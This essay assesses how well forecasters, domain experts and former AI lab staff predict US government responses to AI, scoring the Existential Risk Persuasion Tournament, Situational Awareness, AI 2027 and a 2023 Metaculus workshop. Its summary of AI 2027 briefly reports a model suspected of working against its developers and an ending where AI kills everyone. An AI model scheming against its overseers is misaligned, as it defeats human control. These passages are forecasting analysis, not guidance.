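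American analysts rarely find out how accurate their forecasts are. Friedman and Zeckhauser observed in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence agencies don't systematically score their own estimates. The agencies had an internal prediction market and had paid for a tournament that showed how to improve on it, but Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that the agencies made negligible use of either approach in their reporting. The accuracy figures available in 2015 might well have led an engineer to predict, wrongly, that the agencies would adopt the method.

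### Experts and superforecasters on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock works, brought 80 superforecasters and 89 experts together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months they forecast catastrophic risks and nearer events, and tried to persuade one another, as *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. It reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?*

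Both groups badly underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
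| AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, which simplifies them somewhat, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than a coin flip.

The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate about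 climate technology, where it was slow. With so few questions, it is hard to tell whether the AI experts knew something or shared a general optimism that happened to be right about AI.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Individual forecasters, expert or not, were no more accurate than a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

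The questions covered AI progress, energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, but not AI regulation. People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so we can't use it to choose between the optimists and the pessimists.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Forecasting Research Institute project, in which a panel of 339 experts answers monthly surveys about AI. The panel includes technical staff at frontier companies, along with highly cited computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public. Of the 277 experts who answered the second survey, 57 worked in industry and 97 at policy think tanks (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

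In the first three surveys, the differences between types of expert, including industry staff and policy people, were small and rarely statistically significant. The industry group mixes frontier-lab engineers with other professionals, so its results may hide a distinct view among the engineers. The median expert thought that AI would assist with 18 percent of American work hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall. All of these groups expected much less progress than the heads of the leading labs did. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute judged from later benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

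No one has published a scored comparison of how well lab staff and security or policy specialists forecast government action. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to ask relevant questions. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), one survey covered security and geopolitics, and another, in May and June 2026, asked how likely a major government is to restrict the release of an AI model. Until such questions resolve, a gap between groups shows only that they disagree. The same is true of the gap in workshops on American AI policy, where forecasters' probabilities averaged 28 percent and experts' averaged 40 percent.

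The panel's work also shows that vague outcomes are hard to score. Since nobody can directly measure whether AI progress has been "slow" or "rapid", the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to predict what the panel itself would say in 2030. Critics then objected to how the institute reported the answers, and it revised its text, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. A forecaster could similarly ask a future panel whether "soft nationalization" has happened, but the forecast would then be about the panel's opinion, which may not match what the government did.

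### Which events would change people's minds

A forecast of a distant event is more useful if it comes with earlier events that should raise or lower it. To find such events, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They first asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then asked which plausible earlier events would change that probability a lot. They turned the answers into 75 questions that could eventually be resolved.

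Eight superforecasters rated the questions by *value of information*, which depends on how far an event would move their estimate and how likely the event is. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 2 percent. An event that would raise that estimate to 50 percent but has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening scores very low on this measure. An event that would raise it to 4 percent and has a 40 percent chance of happening scores higher.

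The interview questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The highest-rated question overall, at 6.34 percent of the maximum possible value, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. The second, at 3.55 percent, was whether AI systems would take over administrative decisions and do serious harm, for instance by keeping at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. A popular website question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13 percent.

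By their own estimates, the experts and the superforecasters both learned a lot from concrete harms. The experts cared more than the superforecasters about whether developers had *aligned* advanced AI, meaning made it behave as intended. If officials resemble the superforecasters here, a worrying alignment test could alarm a lab's staff but not officials in Washington, who might become concerned only after someone was hurt. This is speculative. The samples were tiny, and since all the experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were fairly skeptical, the difference may reflect their views on risk rather than their expertise. Nobody has yet run the exercise with a political event as the outcome, such as the US government taking control of a lab.

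### What lab work adds to a political forecast

An example with invented numbers shows how much early knowledge of a capability could help a forecaster. Suppose outsiders think a dangerous capability has a 40 percent chance of appearing this year, and the government would intervene with 10 percent probability if it appeared and 2 percent if it didn't. Outsiders should then put the chance of intervention at 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 5 percent. A lab employee who has seen early tests and thinks the capability has a 90 percent chance of appearing should put the chance of intervention at about 9 percent.

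Suppose the employee thinks that any sensible government would act on such a capability, and raises the 10 percent to 60. The forecast rises to 54 percent. The employee was right about the technology, but is now much further off than the outsider who knew nothing about it. Knowing about a capability early helps more when the government is likely to respond, but the forecast always depends heavily on the chance of a response, which lab work does little to help estimate.

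People can misjudge even the technology itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, describes a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved a great deal since, so the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is a more lasting finding than the slowdown.

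Engineers can normally correct their mistakes because they see an experiment fail within days or weeks. They get no such feedback on their predictions about Congress, which they make rarely and seldom write down. Practice could help, though Yagudin and colleagues gave only a 33 percent chance that expertise, basic training and regular forecasting are together enough to match the best forecasters. Tetlock's better forecasters also did well outside their own fields, so good forecasting habits may carry over to subjects where technical knowledge doesn't.

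Apart from the small minority who negotiate with the government, lab staff have little chance to learn how agencies work. They may also wrongly expect legislatures to move as fast as AI development does. Sarma and colleagues note that four frontier developers released major models within 25 days in late 2025, each of which briefly led the field. Forecasters can correct for this by starting from a base rate, such as how often Congress has passed a law within a year of a technological scare. Base rates fail too. Anyone who assumed that the Trump administration would leave model releases alone would have missed the order of June 2026.

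The RAND review is about when AGI will arrive, but many of its criticisms also apply to forecasts of government. Language models drafted most of the review under the researchers' direction. No forecast of AGI has resolved, so nobody has a track record on it. Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers' knowledge of the field against superforecasters' skill at forecasting. They trace the experts' disagreements to three questions: whether current methods can reach AGI, how fast AI will then spread through the economy, and how fast it will keep improving. Government appears mainly as something that might slow the spread. The review does not separately discuss how to forecast what a state will do, although a state could delay or speed up any of these three developments.

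The review's most useful recommendation here is to ask conditional questions. An official learns little from a forecast that some event has a 20 percent chance, because it doesn't show whether anything she does would change that chance. She would learn more by asking how the probability differs with and without a testing law. But her own decisions would then be part of the forecast, and the review warns that forecasts can influence what they predict. This problem is worse for politics than for technology, because the people whose behavior is being predicted can read the forecast. For example, if a former lab employee tells officials that they will end up running the AI industry, some of them may start to consider it.

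## Former OpenAI researchers predict a government AI project

Two former OpenAI employees have published forecasts of what the US government will do about advanced AI and when. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the company's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI smarter than people, until OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he predicts AGI by 2027 and a government AI project by 2027 or 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on policy at OpenAI and left the same year in a public split. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which officials gradually gain control of the leading AI company.

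### The argument for a government project

In *IV. The Project*, the essay's chapter on government, Aschenbrenner expected AI to beat people with doctorates at solving problems by about 2025 or 2026, and to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would start to automate software engineering and other office jobs. Along the way, people would see a terrifying demonstration, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or hacks critical systems on its own. Leading scientists, executives and officials would come to agree that AGI was close and that *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people, would soon follow.

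Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and that people in the Pentagon and Congress would ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs was fairly likely to help trigger the decision to start one.

He argued that officials would find private control unacceptable because no startup could protect its models from a foreign intelligence service that made stealing them its first priority, and because chief executives would command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He also thought that competing companies would struggle to agree on a delay if safety tests gave unclear results, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow to help.

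He predicted that the leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and compared the merger to the commitments that labs made to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He said this might mean literal nationalization but didn't think it had to. He expected something more like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government.

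Aschenbrenner cites the responses to Covid and the atomic bomb as evidence that the government will suddenly start to take AI seriously. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The government moved more slowly on the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter of 1939 it set up a committee, which gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. The committee then ignored a British report of March 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until that December.

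These examples support his claim that governments act late and then dramatically, but they are weaker evidence about the form of the response. In the pandemic, the government bought hundreds of millions of vaccine doses, and the companies that made them stayed private and kept competing. The Manhattan Project began during a world war, when there was no atomic industry to merge. Both are also cases in which the government acted, and a fair reference class would include the warnings it ignored.

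Much of the chapter argues that the country will need a government project, but Aschenbrenner says his main claim is that one will happen. The need supports the prediction only if officials see it and agree on the remedy. He reports that most of his friends in San Francisco had never considered the idea, and most found it obvious once he explained it. This suggests that people close to the technology had thought little about the government, so their agreement is weak evidence.

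### Washington in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, stays a few months ahead of its American and Chinese rivals. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland ranks first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, and Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

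In the *AI 2027* scenario, the Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research, although the department's bureaucracy slows the results. The notes specify an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract that avoids most procurement rules. The authors aren't at all confident of this detail and chose it to be concrete.

By January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that it keeps from the public. About 50 officials know what it can do: 15 in the White House, 10 each at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and 5 at the US AI Safety Institute. In February the company presents the model to the National Security Council. Officials care most about its hacking ability, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staffer drafts a memo of options,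 up to full nationalization. The president's advisers, who come from the tech industry, argue against nationalization, so the president only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. China then steals the model, and the White House puts military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team.

In May the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to hold a security clearance within two months. Some foreign employees and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs. Britain is uninformed because OpenBrain promised British testers access before "deployment", which it defines as public release.

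By August, AI systems dominate AI research, and the White House is alarmed. It tightens export controls on chips, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, and draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take rival companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. The transfer would raise the company's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's researchers suspect their newest model of working against them. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House amends the contract to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

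The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races ahead and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, according to *AI 2027*'s own summary, the United States combines its leading projects and brings in outside researchers, who help solve the problem. The Oversight Committee then controls the AI. A co-author told Lawfare that the committee includes company heads and the president.

In AI 2027, almost all of the government's power over OpenBrain before the endings comes from a contract that the company agreed to. Congress passes no important law, and the government buys no shares. AI 2027 assumes that Congress and the courts would be too slow, divided, deferential or badly informed to stop a lab, so only the White House could. So far, the White House has been a good guess for where government action would come from, since it produced both the June 2026 order on testing and the September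 accord.

At publication, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought AI progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

### How the government claims have turned out

The table takes each deadline at its latest reading, so Aschenbrenner's "27/28" runs to the end of 2028.

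| Forecast | Government claim | Due | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The mood turns somber and officials ask if the US needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Partly met |
| Aschenbrenner | Some form of government AGI project begins | 2027–28 | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner | The leading labs merge into it | 2027–28 | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner | Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | 2027–28 | Not yet due |
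| Aschenbrenner | The core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026–28 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* | The leading lab assures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests | Late 2025 | Met |
| *AI 2027* | The Pentagon significantly expands its contracts with the leading lab | Late 2026 | Partly met |
| *AI 2027* | About 50 officials know the full abilities of an unreleased model | January 2027 | Not yet due |
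| *AI 2027* | Military and intelligence staff join the lab's security team | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* | Everyone who works on the lab's models needs a clearance | July 2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* | The White House plans to seize rivals' data centers | August 2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* | Officials and company leaders share an Oversight Committee | October 2027 | Not yet due |

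No claim has clearly failed, mainly because few of the predicted dates have passed. The one marked "met" was easy to predict, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let government testers examine their models.

In November 2024, earlier than Aschenbrenner expected, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. The government did not adopt the idea. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that uses AI for scientific research, and his order compared it to the Manhattan Project. A generous grader could call that "some form of government AGI project". But private companies still train the frontier models and decide when to start, so it isn't a government-led project in the sense used here. Trump also chose a leader for a Super Intelligence Force in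 October 2026, but its name isn't enough to show that it is such a project.

The Pentagon also awarded its contracts in July 2025, more than a year earlier than *AI 2027* predicted, and to four developers rather than one. The number matters because the government in the story favors a single leading developer and plans to give it the other developers' computers. In 2026 the Pentagon instead threatened one of its suppliers, Anthropic, with the Defense Production Act. A smaller detail became wrong within two months of publication, when the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute.

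*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) also marks Aschenbrenner's government project "open". Its author says that AI probably wrote more than 30 percent of the text, and he runs a website that tracks the same verdicts, so his grades need checking against the essay. He grades whether the US launches a "formal" AGI project, but Aschenbrenner predicted only "some form" of one. He also leaves out Aschenbrenner's more specific claims about a merger and trillions from Congress. He promises to state in advance what evidence would change each verdict, and does so for four technical claims but not for the government project.

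People can therefore read the prediction very differently. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, takes it as a call for the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history, while Aschenbrenner compares the project to defense contracting. A fair test would be whether at least one frontier training run is part of a government-led project by December 31, 2028. Aschenbrenner might object that this is stricter than what he wrote, but programs like the Genesis Mission would pass a weaker test.

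### How the technical claims have turned out

More of the technical claims can now be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, graded its own work by comparing actual progress with the scenario's pace on 15 quantitative predictions. Overall, progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Seven of the predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within categories first. A plain average would have given 75 percent.

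| Forecast | Technical or economic claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track in June 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner | Investment in AI accelerates toward a trillion dollars | Ahead of the forecast |
| Aschenbrenner | Open models fade, and secret methods protect a US lead | Wrong: 3 to 6 months behind in June 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner | Models can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Not yet due |
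| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027* | A lab reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead | 0 to 2 months |

The table's outcomes for Aschenbrenner's predictions come from the two-year scorecard. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent check of *AI 2027*, was more favorable than the forecasters' own. It found that what they had predicted for August 2025 had happened by September.

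Flawed grading may partly explain the miss on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59 percent of those had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those problems make up about a sixth of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might still have scored no more than 84 percent.

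The authors' estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was also well behind the story. They said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the story and valuations had roughly caught up with it.

The June 2026 scorecard's verdict on Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was out of date by August. The scorecard had put AI revenue well behind his $100 billion, with OpenAI earning at a rate of $25 billion or more a year and Anthropic around $20 billion. By August, Reuters was reporting that Anthropic's annual rate had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*), and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Together the two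 companies were over his figure, though no single lab was.

The judgment that models can't yet replace an AI researcher has held up better, although they are getting closer. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still chose what to work on.

Aschenbrenner's clearest technical mistake affects his forecast about government. He expected open models, which anyone can download, to fade, so that locking down the American labs would keep superintelligence from China. If an open model arrives a few months after the best secret one, tight security gains only those months. The scorecard's author concludes that this weakens the case for a government project. A commenter replied that an open model so far behind the leaders does little to reduce the urgency of an arms race. Who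 is right depends on whether a few months would matter in a conflict. Aschenbrenner thought they could be decisive, so his argument can survive the mistake, but it now depends on a smaller lead.

So far, we can infer little about *AI 2027*'s accuracy on government from its accuracy on technology. If officials react to what AI can do, slower progress should delay them too. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the security clearances predicted for May 2027, 25 months after publication, would come after 38 months, in the middle of 2028. The Oversight Committee would move from October 2027 to early 2029. But the Pentagon's contracts came more than a year earlier than predicted, even though the technology was advancing more slowly than predicted. So the timing of at least some government decisions doesn't follow AI's abilities, and we can't correct the political forecast simply by delaying every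 event in proportion.

### Soft nationalization and public shares

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke made a rival prediction two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, in *Soft Nationalization: How the US Government Will Control AI Labs* (2024). They thought a single government project was unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. They expected the government to choose from many policy tools and use more of them as its security worries grew, with full nationalization as a last resort.

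Cheng and Katzke's prediction of gradually increasing government control fits 2026 better than a merger of the labs does. The government used several tools: contracts, testing agreements, the June order and the September accord. But most were voluntary, and they gave officials more information than control. Events moved in the predicted direction, but a prediction of gradual change with no dates is very hard to get wrong. It would fail if the government lost interest or went straight to a takeover.

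The three forecasts are also more similar than they look. For most of its story, *AI 2027* describes soft nationalization, since the government gains each new power through a contract. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing would also describe soft nationalization if he didn't expect the labs to merge. The forecasts mainly disagree about whether competing labs will survive and who will decide when training starts. Neither question was settled by December 2026, although the labs were still competing fiercely.

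A debate about nationalization did begin in 2026, but it was largely about money. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. In June Trump said he wanted to meet AI executives to discuss a government stake that could benefit the public. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) cites a July report that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake, then worth about $42.6 billion, to ease political pressure.

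Such a stake would give the state part ownership and a share of any profits, but not necessarily a say over training. The half stake Sanders proposed could give it far more power, depending on the voting rights. Neither proposal would require researchers to move to a secret site. In *AI 2027*, the government worries about public anger and responds with job training and unemployment insurance, but not until August 2027. The real proposals were much bolder and came more than a year before that date.

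Trump's earlier deals were a better guide to this than the Manhattan Project. His administration acquired stakes in US Steel and Intel in 2025. Both AI forecasts appeared before those deals and could hardly have drawn on them, but anyone making a forecast at the end of 2025 could have. Knowing how a model works would not have helped much in predicting this.

Adam Thierer argued against public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said that in a market, firms find out which ideas work by trying them, while a government with a stake would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He preferred broad taxes to address the worry that a few people will collect all the gains, and rules that apply to everyone to address other risks. Techdirt's Mike Masnick had more practical doubts about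 the plan, asking how the money would reach the public and who would bear the loss if AI companies fell in value.

Thierer says that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. He dates the latest calls for nationalizing AI to the debut of ChatGPT, and then to Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a leap in capability makes radical ideas respectable. But if such calls always come, they are weak evidence that a takeover will follow. The US government did take control of the telephone system in 1918, during the First World War, and returned it a year later.

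### Whether these forecasts are a fair test

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo are known in this connection because people read their forecasts, so they may not represent people who have worked at AI labs. Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on an essay about the coming years that he wrote in August 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the essay later read like a slightly garbled history of what had happened, and notes that OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it. He therefore made those forecasts before he had inside knowledge. Among the essay's correct predictions was a government action, the sweeping American controls on chip exports that arrived in October 2022.

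Some people will always have a good early record by luck. If 100 people each publish five predictions that amount to coin flips, about three of them will get all five right. The 2021 essay made many claims, some quite specific, so luck probably doesn't explain its whole record, but we should discount that record somewhat because we know about the essay only after the fact.

*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* have less of this problem because their authors were already well known, and readers noticed the forecasts before anyone knew how they would turn out. They may still have become famous for being dramatic rather than accurate. A forecast that the government would sign a series of voluntary agreements would have found fewer readers. Their technology forecasts, at least, weren't unusual. Respondents to a separate survey expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of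 2025, when the actual score was 81 percent, and they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

Both forecasts also reached people who could help make them true. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report in favor of more government involvement in securing AI research, says Aschenbrenner brought the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. Vice President JD Vance has said that he read *AI 2027*, according to *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* found that the Pentagon has also ordered "risk forecasting" in its contracts with AI companies, so that new models don't take the department by surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the reasoning behind this dubious.

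The critique *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on securitization theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of national security partly because influential people convince others that it is one. On this view, Aschenbrenner's essay helps create the emergency it predicts. He said that his main claim was descriptive, but he also wrote that if the project is inevitable, it had better start early. He also has a financial interest in the outcome, having founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

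Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that they were "emphatically" not trying to make their story come true and hoped it wouldn't. SE Gyges suspected that they were, and read the story as a version of OpenAI's business plan, because in one ending the government shuts down the leading company's rivals and gives it their computers. This reading is hard to reconcile with the way Kokotajlo left OpenAI. He has since written a sequel, which he told Lawfare conveys policy recommendations and assumes that the government follows them, so it shouldn't be scored as a forecast.

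There is little evidence so far that either forecast changed policy. The government didn't adopt the Manhattan Project that the commission proposed, and a vice president reading a story doesn't show that he acted on it. If officials start a project in 2028 because the essay persuaded them, Aschenbrenner's prediction will have come true, but this would be evidence of his influence rather than of how well lab experience helps people understand governments.

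The open deadlines are a bigger obstacle to judging either forecast now. Suppose that in June 2024 someone gave a government project a 50 percent chance of starting by the end of 2028, spread evenly over the four and a half years. By December 2026, after two and a half years without one, the estimate should have fallen to

(0.5 × 2/4.5) / (1 − 0.5 × 2.5/4.5) ≈ 31 percent.

Someone who put the whole 50 percent in 2027 and 2028, as Aschenbrenner's dates imply, should still say 50 percent, because nothing was supposed to have happened yet. Events so far neither support nor weaken his forecast. Neither Aschenbrenner nor *AI 2027* gave a probability for the government's actions, so nobody can compute Brier scores for their forecasts, even after the deadlines pass. Participants in a workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* did estimate a 34 percent chance that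 a US government-led project builds the first AI system of a very advanced kind.

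## Two workshops that put odds on American AI policy

Two workshops, one in 2023 and one in 2025, brought professional forecasters and AI experts together to estimate the probabilities of different US government responses to AI. Some of the 2023 forecasts have reached their deadlines, but the main 2025 forecast may not be resolved until 2035.

### What the 2023 workshop predicted

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast public questions, and it hires some people with strong records as "Pro Forecasters". In spring 2023 it ran a two-day workshop on AI policy with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 people took part, in teams that mixed technical experts, policy experts and at least one Pro Forecaster. On average, only 5 or 6 people answered each question. Aldred (2023) reported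 the median answers in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* and cautioned readers against treating them as fully authoritative. He didn't separate the experts' answers from the forecasters', so readers can't tell which group did better.

The organizers began with four fictional versions of 2030. In one, a terrorist cell uses a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal builds support for a treaty that limits AI training. In another, a company secretly has an AI system improve itself, and humanity is extinct. The experts listed developments that could push the world toward each version. The organizers and experts then matched the most important developments to policies, and the teams estimated how likely those policies were.

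The participants were most hopeful about restricting how AI models use *APIs*, the channels through which one program calls on another, and about banning the open release of models above a certain power. That spring, programmers had begun to build agents such as Auto-GPT, which call a language model over and over, and the participants expected such agents to start improving the software around the model. They put the chance of this at 90 percent without API restrictions, 67 percent with them, and 60 percent with both policies. Yet they gave only a 7 percent chance that the US would restrict APIs by 2027, and a 5 percent chance that it would adopt both policies.

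| Event | Deadline | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must report large training runs | 2026 | 15% | Yes, if a rule that was later revoked counts | 0.7225 |
| The US limits computing power for AI training (no "moderate catastrophe") | 2025 | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| The US president takes a public stance against AI racing | 2025 | 8.5% | No | 0.0072 |
| The Chinese president does so | 2025 | 5% | Apparently no | 0.0025 |
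| Both candidates discuss AI meaningfully in a 2024 presidential debate | 2024 | 40% | No | 0.1600 |
| The US limits computing capacity | 2027 | 15% | Open | |
| The US restricts APIs | 2027 | 7% | Open | |
| Chips must carry software that tracks their use | 2028 | 7% | Open | |
| The US and China sign a treaty on mutual transparency about large training runs | 2030 | 16% | Open | |

In the September 2024 debate, Kamala Harris said that the United States should win the race on AI, and Donald Trump didn't address the subject. The Metaculus question *US restricts compute before 2026?* resolved as "no".

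The five scored forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.18, barely better than the 0.20 from giving every event a probability of zero. The result depends more on the wording of the reporting-rule question than on the other four forecasts combined. If the rule doesn't count, the workshop's score falls to 0.04 and the score for always saying zero falls to 0.

The participants also gave a 45 percent chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, by 2027. Open-source developers had done so by 2024, so the squared error is 0.30. The participants gave a 50 percent chance that three of the largest labs would jointly commit to constrain AI development or deployment before 2027. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Because the forecast was 50 percent, the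 squared error is 0.25 whether or not this promise counts.

### The reporting rule of October 2023

Five months after Aldred's report, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, very powerful models, defined as those that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. They also had to report the results of safety tests. The order drew on the Defense Production Act, so it needed no vote in Congress. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

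Aldred describes the event as "required reporting of large training runs by 2026" but doesn't give the full resolution criteria. If a requirement at any time before 2026 was enough, the event happened and the squared error is (1 − 0.15)² = 0.7225. If the requirement had to be in force when 2026 began, the event didn't happen and the squared error is 0.15² = 0.0225.

The first reading is more natural, because people normally take "by 2026" as a deadline for something to happen. One of the organizers, Future of Life Institute executive director Anthony Aguirre, also described the order in similar terms, calling "reporting those AI training runs" an important step, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. So the workshop's forecast was probably badly wrong, though a single miss can't show that the group was badly calibrated.

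Public forecasting sites had several questions that sounded almost the same but could resolve differently. In Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025), 106 forecasters gave a 15 percent chance that the requirements would still be in place at the end of 2025, the same figure as the workshop's. Manifold, where people bet play money, had a version called *Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place*, which stood at 12 percent. It specified the training threshold, the information companies must provide, and December 31, 2025, as the date on which the rules had to be in force. Because Biden's order was gone, low probabilities were right for the Metaculus and Manifold questions, though they were wrong for the workshop's.

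The Metaculus question *Will the US require purchasers of large numbers of GPUs to report* was about buyers of AI chips (GPUs) and what they use them for. It was still open at about 21 percent in December 2024, more than a year after Biden's order. The order required owners of very large computing clusters to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power, but it didn't require ordinary buyers to report how they used their chips. A workshop participant who pictured chip tracking when answering the question could reasonably have said 15 percent.

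People who bet on a question, even with play money, have a reason to stretch its wording. On Manifold's *Will the US government require AI labs to run safety/alignment evals*, someone who had bet "yes" argued that Biden's order should settle the question once the government had written its testing standards. But the order only required labs to report test results, and the question required a duty to run tests and meet a standard.

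Sometimes a change of policy makes a forecasting question impossible to resolve. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) was about whether the government would find that a model had passed the 10²⁶ threshold. Forecasters gave this a 90 percent chance, and Metaculus annulled the question when Trump took office. The forecasters may have been right that a model would pass the threshold, but the government no longer had to make that finding.

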